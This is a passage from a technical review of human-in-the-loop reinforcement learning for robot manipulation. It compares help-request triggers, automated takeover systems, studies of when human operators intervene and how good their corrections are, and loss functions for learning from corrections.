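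The test used a simulated expert and a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube. SPARQ reached a success rate of 100%, compared with 61% for a robot without help, and made half as many requests as a robot that always asked. But a robot that asked at random moments also reached 100%, with slightly fewer requests per success (0.63, compared with 0.66 for SPARQ). Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help is useful at almost any time. They also report that SPARQ spread its requests more evenly. The experiment is much stronger evidence for asking less often than for asking when progress stalls.

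It also does not show how SPARQ performs once the budget runs out. The figures imply an allowance of about five requests per episode, and even the robot that always asked for help used only 27% of it. When no budget remains, the algorithm carries out the robot's own action, however dangerous the state. The waiting period can also block an urgent request before the budget runs out.

The trigger also works less well later in training. The recommended settings are based on the size of early performance drops, and the user tunes them only once per task. A policy that already succeeds every time can't improve, so the rule classifies it as stalled and keeps requesting help. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H noticed these requests and suggest switching them off once the success rate has stayed high for a while.

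*When to Ask for Help* uses a different trigger. The robot requests help when it has entered an irreversible state, such as after pushing an object off the table. It learns to recognise and avoid these states, but because the request comes only after the mishap, prevention depends on what the robot has learned. Refusing help at that point would mostly waste time, because the robot cannot continue practising without the object.

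These triggers don't test whether help will be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to check that as well. From 134 simulated exploration missions, their model learned to estimate how much progress the robot would make with and without help. A critic trained alongside these estimates decides when to alert the operator. Most alerts came when the robot was likely to stay stuck, especially if help was likely to free it.

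A study with 20 participants compared the learned alerts with fixed rules. Participants supervised a four-legged Spot robot while checking its photographs. The fixed rules alerted them when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In ten-minute sessions, there were fewer learned alerts than fixed-rule alerts (10.7 against 17.0), and a larger share of them led to an intervention that got the robot exploring again (63% against 47%). The robot also explored 14% more ground with the learned alerts. The number of alerts was not capped, but unnecessary ones were penalized during training. The robot's navigation software didn't change during the study, so the results don't show whether the learned alerts would suit a policy that is still improving.

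### Software that takes over instead

Another way to limit human help is to automate the takeovers. Three systems from 2026 do this for robot arms. All three build on HIL-SERL or its predecessor, SERL, and train on the automatic corrections.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, which uses simple geometric rules instead of a person to steer the robot during training. A person first demonstrates the task once and marks a stretch of the path where the part makes contact. During training, software compares the gripper's position with a window that moves forward along the path over time. If the gripper is more than 2 cm away, a motion planner steers it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards. If the gripper has made almost no progress along the marked stretch for 20 steps, the software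 moves it to a safe point and replays that part of the demonstration. A person still labels the successes.

Of six tasks with a fixed starting position, AutoSERL reached 50 successes out of 50 sooner than HIL-SERL on three, equally fast on two and later on one. For example, AutoSERL learned to hang a spoon on a hook in 35 minutes, while HIL-SERL took 70.

AutoSERL also provides the clearest evidence that a trigger can stop being useful as training continues. Normally the software stops intervening for good after a successful episode with fewer than ten automatic interventions. When Liu and colleagues left it on throughout training on a drawer-opening task, performance peaked at about 19,500 steps and then declined. They think the policy came to depend on the corrections, or that the software misclassified the policy's small, careful movements as being stuck. Switching the software off too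 early also hurt performance. With a limit of 50 interventions instead of ten, it stopped before the policy had received enough guidance.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, base the trigger on estimated progress. They first train a value function on recorded successes and failures, in which the value $V$ rises from 0 at the start of a successful attempt to 1 at the end. A low value alone doesn't trigger a takeover, because regrasping an object can lower it briefly. The system looks at the recent trend:

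$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\left[\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\right]$$

$\Delta V$ is the change in value over one step, $\epsilon$ is the change expected in a healthy attempt, and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. The sum measures how far the robot has fallen behind over the last $K$ steps. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the value stays at 0.3 for ten steps, the sum is 0.2 (ignoring the weights) and $R_t$ is 0.14. At a value of 0.9, the same stall gives an $R_t$ of only 0.02. The lower $R_t$ avoids needless takeovers near the end of a task, but it could leave a part stuck just short of its slot.

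When a learned estimate of $R_t$ crosses a fixed threshold, the system searches a memory of earlier interventions for the most similar situation and retrieves a promising state that the robot reached later in that attempt. A separate policy, trained by imitation, steers the robot towards that state. The person still watches and takes over when the recovery fails or the situation is unsafe. There is no limit on the person's help.

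Deng and colleagues report 57% fewer human interventions and an 8.6% higher average success rate than HIL-SERL. Human interventions covered 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL, and the success rate was 88%, compared with 81%. Each method was tested 20 times on each of five tasks, so the difference is seven successes out of 100, which could easily be chance. In a later comparison by the same group, reported in *UniIntervene++*, both methods had an average success rate of 83.67%.

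The reduction in human control looks better supported. In the later comparison, human control fell by 65%, from 54.0% to 18.8% of steps. However, for inserting a tube and wiping a whiteboard, UniIntervene's coverage is identical in both papers (15.8% and 10.9%), while HIL-SERL's is much higher in the second. The researchers may have reused UniIntervene's earlier results and measured only HIL-SERL again. If so, part of the larger reduction reflects a change in how much the operator helped HIL-SERL.

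AutoSERL did less well in that comparison than in its own paper. It averaged a success rate of 73.67%, and people controlled 14.3% of the steps. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper closed without grasping it. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path without reopening the gripper, so the robot carried on without the ring. The tasks in AutoSERL's own paper all began with the object already in the gripper.

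UniIntervene's value function and threshold stay fixed while the policy learns. UniIntervene++ is designed to remove that weakness by replacing the fixed trigger with a scheduler. The scheduler repeatedly chooses between the learning policy, a controller that steers towards a point on a successful demonstration, and a scripted program that locates the objects and plans movements and grasps. The scheduler also learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the task reward minus a penalty for each use of the controller or the program. This is the penalty method described earlier, applied to software instead of people.

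If the script works better early on, the scheduler could keep selecting it even after the policy has caught up. To prevent this, the system runs the policy unassisted for a short period at regular intervals. These unassisted periods get longer after several good results in a row and shorter after large deviations or safety problems. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

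UniIntervene++ reached an average success rate of 89.67%, with people controlling 0.77% of the steps and automatic helpers controlling about another 55%. Most of the automatic help depended on a script written for each task. When the researchers removed the script from two of the tasks, the success rate fell to zero on both, the same as without any help. Some of the operator's work has therefore moved to whoever writes the scripts. An operator also still has to be available to take over for safety. In the ring task, a person steered for about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes of training, mostly early on, when the policy was most likely to do something unsafe.

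## When do people take over, and how good are their corrections?

Designing an automatic trigger requires assumptions about when a robot needs help, and simulating a supervisor also requires assumptions about how good the help is. Few studies have checked these assumptions against real operators. *Q-OIL* did so in the most detail. It recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm and compared their takeovers with the behaviour of a well-trained reference policy.

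### Eight supervisors and a reference policy

The participants already knew how to operate robots remotely. Each supervised three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, while the robot learned with HIL-SERL's method. They watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse. Participants controlled the robot for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 time steps in the 24 runs, an intervention coverage of roughly 20%.

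The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task, together with a value function $V^*(s)$ for states and a critic $Q^*(s,a)$ for actions. Because the only reward comes at success, the value of a state reflects how far it is from success:

$$V^*(s) \approx \gamma^{\,d(s)}$$

Here $d(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy would need to finish from state $s$. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a state 30 steps from success has a value of 0.74, and one 60 steps away has a value of 0.55.

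### Takeovers follow a loss of progress

In the recorded sessions, the robot's actions scored almost the same at the moment of a takeover as at other times. Takeovers differed in the steps before them, where the value had levelled off or fallen. This held for every participant and every task. Some earlier simulated supervisors, such as the one in *RLIF*, instead take over when the robot's current action is much worse than the best one available. If people did the same, the robot's actions would score worse at takeovers than at other times.

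The study's protocol partly explains this result. Participants were supposed to intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, so one would expect a lack of progress before takeovers.

Slow reactions could produce the same pattern. If the arm knocks over a can and the person reacts half a second later, the robot's action may be reasonable again by then, but the value has already dropped. The data therefore show that the current action alone is a poor predictor of takeovers, but not whether people judge progress over time or respond late to single mistakes.

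### Corrections are often worse than demonstrations

To grade a human action, the researchers estimated how many steps the task would still take after it, $n(s,a)$, and divided this by the number after the best action in the same state, $n(s,a^*)$:

$$\text{suboptimality}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

A perfect action scores 1, and an action that doubles the remaining time scores 2. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16.

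The second figure is surprisingly high, given that a single action is brief and a good policy could usually undo it in a step or two. Some corrections may have had serious consequences, such as dropping the object. Others may have happened so close to success that one wasted step multiplied the remaining time. The critic may also have misjudged human actions that the reference policy rarely tried.

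Another measure depends less on judging individual actions. It takes how many steps closer to success the robot got during a takeover and divides that by the number of steps the takeover lasted. A 20-step takeover that moves the robot from 60 steps away from success to 50 scores 0.5. The reference policy's pace is 1, and 83.0% of takeovers scored below that. 30.1% of all takeovers scored below zero, meaning they left the robot further from success than before.

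Corrections still helped on balance. The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, though the low end of that range is close to chance.

### People may be solving the task differently

The researchers also compared the corrections with the actions the finished policies would have chosen in the same states. The policies chose other actions, which had higher values. Since people and policies both succeeded in about 70–80% of attempts, the researchers concluded that they were often using different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A supervisor can't see which solution the policy is learning, and may steer it towards another.

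This evidence is indirect, because clumsier actions along the same route would also have lower values. If people did take other routes, some of their corrections were probably better than their scores suggest. For example, a reference policy that always grasps from the left may undervalue a good approach from the right. In either case, copying every correction could teach the robot a mixture of strategies, so the Q-OIL algorithm uses corrections mainly to guide exploration.

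### A model of takeover timing

The researchers turned their first finding into a simulated supervisor, which they call the progress-aware model. The change in value over the last $k$ steps, $\Delta_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, determines the probability $p_t$ that it intervenes at time $t$:

$$p_t = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{when } \Delta_t < \delta \\ \beta & \text{when } \Delta_t \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

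The threshold $\delta$ sets how little progress counts as a problem. The probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allow for human unpredictability, so the modeled person sometimes ignores a problem and sometimes steps in without one.

The settings that best matched the human data across all tasks and participants together were $k = 9$ and $\delta = -0.158$. The paper describes the model in terms of stalled progress, but because the threshold is negative, a robot standing still doesn't meet the condition; the value has to fall by more than 0.158 within nine steps. For a robot 30 steps from success, a drop of 0.158 means falling back to about 54 steps away. Such a sharp drop also fits a delayed reaction to one serious mistake.

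The researchers tested how well three models predicted human interventions in held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of interventions that the model predicted.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Based on the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Based on recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

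The progress-aware model did best, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted were false alarms. These figures imply it predicted an intervention on about 29% of steps, more than three times as often as people intervened.

### Ranking algorithms with a simulated supervisor

A simulated supervisor can be useful if it identifies which learning algorithms will work best with real people, even if it does not predict individual takeovers. To test this, the researchers had four participants supervise six algorithms on two of the tasks, for 48 runs in total. They ranked the algorithms by final success rate and repeated the experiment with each simulated supervisor. The simulated corrections came from a partly trained policy that succeeded 50–70% of the time, to reflect imperfect human help.

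They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of algorithms and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of algorithm $i$. The progress-aware model produced the same order as the real users, so $\rho$ was 1.0.

A random ordering of six algorithms would match perfectly only once in 720 tries, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. However, some algorithms may be better than others under almost any supervisor. The human ranking is also uncertain because it rests on only eight runs per algorithm. Another four participants might have reversed two neighbouring algorithms with similar results, which would lower $\rho$ to 0.94. Three of the six algorithms were closely related: Q-OIL, a version without imitation, and the method Q-OIL becomes when its bonus for corrections is set to zero. The test is therefore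 weak evidence of how the model would rank a wider range of algorithms.

In the comparison, the choice of simulated supervisor affected the results. HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, looked better when takeovers depended on the current action, while HIL-SERL improved when takeovers came at random times.

### The same person, at different moments

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) measured how consistently people time their takeovers. Two operators watched 100 videos of a pretrained policy failing at 52 tasks. They saw each video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the takeover times varied by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% varied by over 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

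At ten steps a second, 3.3 seconds is 33 steps, so methods such as *RLIF*, which penalise the step just before a takeover, may penalise an action that had nothing to do with the failure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened in their USB insertion task, where *RLIF* did poorly. The task demands precision, and the operator's view was partly blocked. The video test may not reflect live supervision exactly, since the operators had no robot to control and, after the first viewing, knew how each video would end.

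People's actions also vary more in some parts of a task than in others. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* analyses 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The operators' actions were similar when they picked up the knot but varied widely where the task required precision. The paper treats this variation as a sign of uncertainty, and its algorithm, SiLRI, relies less on human actions where those actions vary more. But variation doesn't always mean poor quality, because two good ways of approaching the hook would also produce it.

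The start of a takeover can be especially poor when the robot is hard to control. In *ROVE* (2026), operators used motion capture to control a humanoid robot with their own bodies. Before taking over, they had to match their pose to the robot's. Even skilled operators often began by hesitating or pulling back a hand. A policy trained to copy these takeovers also hesitated and did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations.

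The researchers therefore separated this adjustment phase from the recovery that followed. When they treated the whole takeover as recovery, the success rate at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. That is a difference of three successes in 20 test attempts, so it could be chance.

A late takeover can also leave the person with a harder problem than the robot had. *ARMADA* (2025) gives the example of a mug that falls off its holder and lands on its side, which makes the task difficult even for a human operator. ARMADA rewinds the robot before the person takes over, and policies improved more with rewinding than without it. Some poor corrections may therefore be due more to the timing of the takeover than to the operator's skill.

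### Novices and experts

The SiLRI paper compares a skilled and an unskilled operator on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator took 99 steps on average to complete an episode, and the unskilled one took 125. When policies were trained with each operator's help, HG-DAgger's results varied considerably between the two, while SiLRI's success rate stayed at around 74%. With only one operator at each level, the experiment cannot separate the effect of skill from other differences between the two people.

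In a larger study of the decision to intervene, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experts to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded robot behaviour in four scenarios and could intervene once in each by giving the robot a new destination. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

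Novices intervened earlier than intermediates and experts, usually citing obvious signs such as a robot that had stopped moving. Experts gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot explored more ground after interventions by experts and intermediates than it did alone, but the difference was not statistically significant for novices. An operator's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of the help, since novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experts at 6.8, while intermediates rated theirs at only 4.2.

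The statistical tests appear to treat each person's four sessions as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. Eight participants didn't provide confidence ratings. The robot wasn't learning, and choosing a destination differs from steering an arm. But the participants explained their decisions in their own words, and many mentioned a lack of progress. These explanations give the first *Q-OIL* finding some support from a different kind of task.

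Waiting was sometimes the best choice. In one scenario, the robot explored more on its own than with human help. One expert said afterwards that, in another scenario, the robot would probably have corrected itself if given more time.

### What operators are told to do

Written instructions also affect when people take over. In the study by Gong and colleagues, the operator was to intervene when failure was "imminent but still recoverable". In *UniIntervene*, the criterion is that the robot is unlikely to make meaningful progress. In the SiLRI procedure, the operator completes the first three to five episodes by hand. The operator leaves the robot alone after a severe deviation, but should intervene earlier in the next episode if a severe deviation occurs twice in the same place.

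These instructions can produce different data from the same policy. Suppose a robot, left alone, would drift away from a slot after two seconds, jam against the rim after four and stay there until the ten-second limit. Under the instruction used by Gong and colleagues, the operator takes over just before the jam, and the correction shows how to avoid it. An operator who waits for progress to stop takes over a little later, and the correction shows how to free a jammed part. Under the SiLRI procedure, if the drift counts as severe, the operator doesn't intervene. The critic then trains on a complete failure, and the log records an episode without a takeover.

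Whether a situation is "still recoverable" also depends on who or what is available to help. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failed attempts by a VLA model in simulation. It found a point from which letting the policy continue met its criterion for recovery in only 14 of them. Adding a separate recovery intervention raised the number to 34. An expert operator may likewise be able to rescue a situation that a novice cannot, and so can wait longer under the same instruction.

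Operators also need to know roughly what the robot can do by itself. In the user study for *MILE* (2025), which models when and how people intervene, participants watched three runs of the policy before supervising it. Without such a preview, an operator's first takeovers may reflect unfamiliarity with the robot as much as its mistakes.

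## How does the robot learn from a correction?

When an operator frees a jammed memory card and hands control back, the log records the operator's actions, the moment of the takeover, the steps before it and the result of the episode. Learning methods differ in which of these they use and in what they assume about the operator. Many recent methods keep HIL-SERL's basic loop and add a loss term or change the reward or the critic's target.

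### Corrections as experience

HIL-SERL assumes the least about the person. Its critic treats human and robot actions alike, so a clumsy correction does little harm as long as the data include its outcome. But learning from a correction can be slow, because the policy moves towards the person's action only once the critic values that action above the policy's own. With a reward only at the end of an episode, this can take thousands of steps. When real users supervised training in *Q-OIL*, HIL-SERL's method failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed.

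Corrections can also include gripper commands. Luo and colleagues train a separate critic for these, because opening, closing and staying put are discrete choices. The critic estimates a value for each option, and the robot carries out the one with the highest value.

### Corrections as actions to copy

Imitation skips the wait for the critic. HG-DAgger trains the policy to make the person's actions as probable as possible:

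$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a^h_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $a^h_i$ is the human action in state $s_i$. The policy starts to change with the first correction, but the method assumes that the person's actions are close to the best available, so it also copies hesitation and detours.

It can also blend two good solutions into a bad one. If half the corrections steer the gripper to the left of a post and half to the right, a policy that outputs a single average action learns to move the gripper straight into the post.

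Many systems therefore use imitation as one term beside the critic's. *Res-HIL* applies this to the residual policy that adjusts its frozen base policy. The adjustment to imitate is the difference between what the person did and what the base policy would have done:

$$a^{\text{res},*} = a^h - a^{\text{base}}$$

If the base policy would move 4 mm to the left and the person moves 1 mm to the right, the residual policy learns to add 5 mm to the right. Tests without the imitation term in the loss showed that it was critical to performance. The loss also rewards actions with a high critic value and penalises large adjustments, so the critic can eventually outweigh a poor correction. How soon this happens depends on the weight the designers give to imitation.

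### Copying less where people are inconsistent

SiLRI, the algorithm in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, adjusts that weight for each state. It fits a model to all the human data that predicts an average human action $\beta(s)$ and a spread $\sigma_\beta(s)$. The policy has to stay near the average, but the permitted distance grows with the spread:

$$\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert \le \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)$$

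The constant $\kappa$ sets how strict the constraint is. A small network enforces it by learning a weight $\lambda(s)$, and the policy minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\Big]$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, the policy follows the critic alone. At 1, both terms count equally, and at 9, imitation has 90% of the weight. $\lambda$ rises while the policy is beyond the permitted distance and decays towards zero once it is within it.

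In practice, the researchers set the limit on the squared distance at $6\sigma_\beta + 0.1$, for actions that range from −1 to 1 in each direction. If people are consistent and the spread $\sigma_\beta$ is 0.02, the limit is 0.22. If the spread is 0.2, the limit is 1.3, which barely constrains the policy. The network for $\lambda$ learns at a hundredth of the speed of the others, because the weight can otherwise grow indefinitely and make training unstable.

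On a trash bin closing task, the researchers replaced the learned weight with a constant of 0.5. The policy improved just as quickly at first but got worse later, as more poor corrections came in. Without any imitation, the policy reached a similar level about 13 minutes later. These results come from only one task, but they fit the idea that imitation is most useful early in training.

Treating inconsistent actions as unreliable works tolerably well in the earlier example of the post, where the average action points at the post but the spread is large, so the constraint is loose. It works badly for a consistent mistake, such as an operator always pressing the card in too hard. The spread is then small, and $\lambda$ grows as long as the policy presses more gently than the constraint permits.

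SiLRI learns to control the gripper by plain imitation, which made it less reliable when conditions changed. When the researchers moved a decorative knot just before the robot tried to grasp it, success fell from 100% to 53%, mostly because the arm followed the knot but the gripper didn't close.

### Weights and penalties for the steps before a takeover

A takeover also suggests that something went wrong just before it. Sirius, a robot learning system from 2023, uses this in weighted imitation. According to *Res-HIL* and *MILE*, it copies the robot's own actions as well as the person's, but gives zero weight to a window of fixed length before each takeover:

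$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i), \qquad w_i = 0 \text{ inside the window}$$

A weight of zero removes the actions that led to the jam from the data, so the policy doesn't copy them, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either. A fixed window also assumes a fixed reaction time. If the person reacts late, the mistake falls outside the window and the policy copies it, while an early reaction makes the window remove good actions.

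In *RLIF*, Luo and colleagues use the takeover as a negative reward instead:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{when the person takes over at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rest of the algorithm is ordinary off-policy reinforcement learning. The algorithm needs no success classifier. It assumes that people tend to take over when the robot is doing badly, but not that their corrections are good.

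Only one step receives the penalty, but the critic passes it back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.97, an action that makes a takeover inevitable 33 steps later has a value of about −0.37. In principle, this lets the critic locate a mistake that the person noticed late, because some actions avoid a takeover before the mistake and none do after it. But this requires many attempts with different actions at that point, and these are scarce on a real robot.

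*Res-HIL* spreads the penalty over several steps from the start and keeps the task reward:

$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda_{\text{int}}\,\rho^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0,\dots,I-1$$

Here $t$ is the last step before the takeover, $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ is the largest penalty, $\rho$ is a number below one that makes the penalty fade, and $I$ is the number of steps penalised. For example, with $\lambda_{\text{int}} = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $I = 3$, the last three steps are penalised by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, or 0.175 in total. Ten takeovers in an episode would subtract 1.75 and outweigh a success reward of 1. *Res-HIL* therefore penalises only the first few takeovers in each episode. With a limit of three, the total penalty in this example can't exceed 0.525. The fading penalty allows for uncertainty about which step caused the problem, but still relies on the cause being within the last $I$ steps.

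### Corrections as comparisons

A correction can also serve as a comparison between two actions in the same state, the person's and the robot's. Gong and colleagues add the following loss to the critic's usual one, with $a^r$ for the robot's action:

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,Q(s,a^r)-Q(s,a^h)}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 if the critic values both actions equally, 0.31 if it values the person's action higher by one, and 1.31 if it values the robot's higher by one. Training therefore raises the value of the person's action relative to the robot's. Gong and colleagues chose this over imitation because direct copying is sensitive to noise in the operator's steering. The policy doesn't have to reproduce a shaky movement, and it can still learn a third action better than both.

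The loss treats the person's action as the better of the two, but in the *Q-OIL* recordings it often was not. The loss also never reaches zero. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, true values lie between 0 and 1, so the largest correct difference is 1, which still leaves a loss of 0.31. The comparison loss therefore keeps pushing the two values apart after they are correct, while the ordinary critic loss pulls them back. The weight on the comparison loss determines where they settle.

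Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, criticise two earlier methods, HACO and PVP, for relying mainly on the critic in this way. They argue that the person's preference can become weaker or distorted before it affects the policy. Their own method applies the comparison to the policy directly:

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a-a^h\rVert-\lVert a-a^r\rVert\big)$$

Here $a$ is the action that the policy would choose now, and $a^r$ is the action that the person overrode. Minimising the loss moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The factor $\beta(s)$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1, unrelated to SiLRI's $\beta$. In states where someone intervened, its training target is

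$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(s,a^h)-Q(s,a))}}$$

The gate should weaken the comparison once the policy performs as well as the person. If the person's action has a value of 0.9, the target is 0.69 when the policy's action has a value of 0.1, and only drops to 0.50 when the policy's action also has a value of 0.9. As long as values stay between 0 and 1, the target can't fall below 0.27, even if the policy has become much better than the person. A separate loss pulls the gate towards zero in states where the robot acted alone, so the comparison mostly affects states where people stepped in.

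### Corrections as a bonus for exploration

*Q-OIL* treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. Each human-controlled step earns a small bonus $b$ on top of the task reward. The method trains two critics with different targets:

$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\,E_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\right]$$

$$y_{\text{opt}} = r + b + \gamma\,E_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\right]$$

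$b$ is zero on the robot's own steps. The policy follows the optimistic critic, $Q_{\text{opt}}$, and also imitates corrections with a weight of about 0.1. Both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never receives a bonus.

Using two critics keeps the robot from learning to cause takeovers. With a single critic, the bonus would also raise the value of the steps that led to the takeover. If the bonus is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99 and a takeover lasts ten steps, the bonuses would total 0.96 when discounted to the start of the takeover. An action that jams the card and brings ten steps of help would then earn almost as much as completing the task. With two critics, each corrected action gains exactly 0.1 and earlier actions gain nothing.

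The problem appeared in a simple world of 20 by 20 squares. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal. With two critics, values rose steadily towards the goal. In the simulated robot tasks, performance with two critics hardly changed for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while performance with one critic fell as the bonus grew.

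The method assumes that the person steers the robot towards useful regions, even if the individual actions are poor. A correction that drops the object gets the same bonus as one that saves it. *Q-OIL* argues that this does no lasting harm, because steps with a bonus become rarer in the training batches as the person intervenes less. But this takes time, and a short run may well finish before the effect has faded. If a person controls 20% of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 5,000, 10% of the stored steps still carry a bonus at the end.

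### What the absence of a takeover can teach

An operator who watches for a minute without touching the controls also provides information. HG-DAgger ignores it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed treating the person's inaction as approval. The extended version by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, expresses this as a set of constraints on a cost $C(s,a)$. The policy always picks the action with the lowest cost. A threshold $B$ separates acceptable actions from bad ones:

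$$C(s,a) \le B \quad \text{for robot actions well before a takeover}$$

$$C(s,a) > B \quad \text{for the last robot actions before it}$$

$$C(s,a^h) < C(s,a') \quad \text{for every other action } a' \text{ during it}$$

For the first two constraints, the training loss is the size of the violation. With $B = 0$, an action that drew no takeover adds 0.3 to the loss if its cost is 0.3, and nothing if its cost is −0.3 or −3. Once an action is acceptable, this part of the training doesn't improve it further. Spencer and colleagues accept this because, they argue, learning the best action everywhere would require asking the expert everywhere, while learning what is good enough takes far less expert input. Their car learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert driving.

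The constraints assume that the person takes over as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable region and never before. To allow for slow reactions, the designer chooses what fraction of the robot's run counts as bad. If an operator looks away for ten seconds, the method still counts everything the robot does in that time as approved.

*MILE* replaces the sharp threshold with a probability. It assumes that people take over when their own action would be clearly better than what they expect from the robot. They have to rely on an expectation because they can't see the robot's next action in advance. The model is

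$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=E_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(E_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\left[\ln\pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s)\right]-c\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the person's own policy and $\hat\pi$ is what the person expects the robot to do. The difference of logarithms measures how much the person favours their own action, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability.

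During training, the robot's policy replaces $\pi_h$, and a second network learns $\hat\pi$. Half of the loss measures how well the two networks together predict when takeovers happen, and the other half measures how well the policy imitates the corrections. A step without a takeover therefore pushes the policy towards what the person expected the robot to do, and a takeover pushes it away from that.

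How much the robot can learn from a person's inaction depends on the effort $c$. For example, the person might consider the expected robot action as good as their own (a difference of 0) or much worse (a difference of 3).

| Effort $c$ | No takeover, good action | No takeover, bad action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2.3% | 37 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 50% | 2 |

An operator's inaction is strong evidence that the robot was doing well if taking over is easy, but weak evidence if taking over is hard, for example because the operator first has to match the robot's pose. The designer sets $c$ by hand, and if the value is too low, reluctance to take over is counted as approval of what the robot was doing.

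*MILE*'s model also depends only on the current state, whereas the operators in *Q-OIL* tended to react to a loss of progress over several steps. In *MILE*'s main simulations, the simulated people followed the same model that the algorithm used for learning, which gave *MILE* an advantage over the methods it was compared with. The paper also reports tests on a real robot and with human participants.

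### Credit for a rescued attempt

If a person frees the jammed card and the attempt succeeds, the robot's steps before the takeover seem to have led to success. The way the critic's targets are computed determines whether it assigns those steps a higher value because of that success.

On-policy methods learn about the behaviour that actually took place. One of them, Sarsa, uses the next action that the robot executed:

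$$y_{\text{on}} = r + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

If the person has taken over, $a_{t+1}$ is the person's action, so the critic learns the value of acting with a person's help rather than alone. More data doesn't remove this bias, because the new data also includes that help. A policy trained on these estimates may rely on help or even seek it. If takeovers make an otherwise good route slower, a robot trained this way learns to avoid that route.

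Off-policy methods compute the learning target using the action that the learner would choose. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, an off-policy method, can still learn the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Ordinary Sarsa can't, unless its target is changed to use the action that the learner would have taken without the interruption. The proof requires that the learner keeps getting chances to try every action in every state.

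HIL-SERL uses an off-policy learning target, but takeovers on a real robot limit the data on what the robot would do by itself. If an operator always steps in when a card jams, there is no record of what the robot would have done next.

In an invented example, the discount factor is 0.95 and a bad push jams the card. A person who takes over from the jammed position earns the reward ten steps later, so the position's value with help is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. The robot alone would succeed one time in ten at the same speed, so the value without help is about 0.06. The critic, a neural network, has no data on the robot's own action there. It generalises from similar data, here the person's successful actions, and may return a value close to 0.60.

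The target for the bad push is then $0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.57$, when it should be 0.06. Suppose a more careful push leads to a position from which the robot succeeds six times in ten, again ten steps later. The target for the careful push is $0.95 \times 0.36 = 0.34$. The critic now gives the push that jams the card a higher value than the careful one, so the policy update makes the bad push more likely.

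This would explain why Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success. If the operator only realigns the card and lets go, the robot has to finish the insertion itself, and the critic learns how often it succeeds. An operator who also completes the insertion leaves the critic with no data on the robot's own actions for that stretch. The SiLRI procedure supplies some of the missing data by leaving the robot alone after a severe deviation, but more episodes fail as a result.

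The two critics in *Q-OIL* don't solve this problem. They stop the bonus from reaching earlier steps, but the task critic still passes the task reward back to those steps, even when the person achieved the success.

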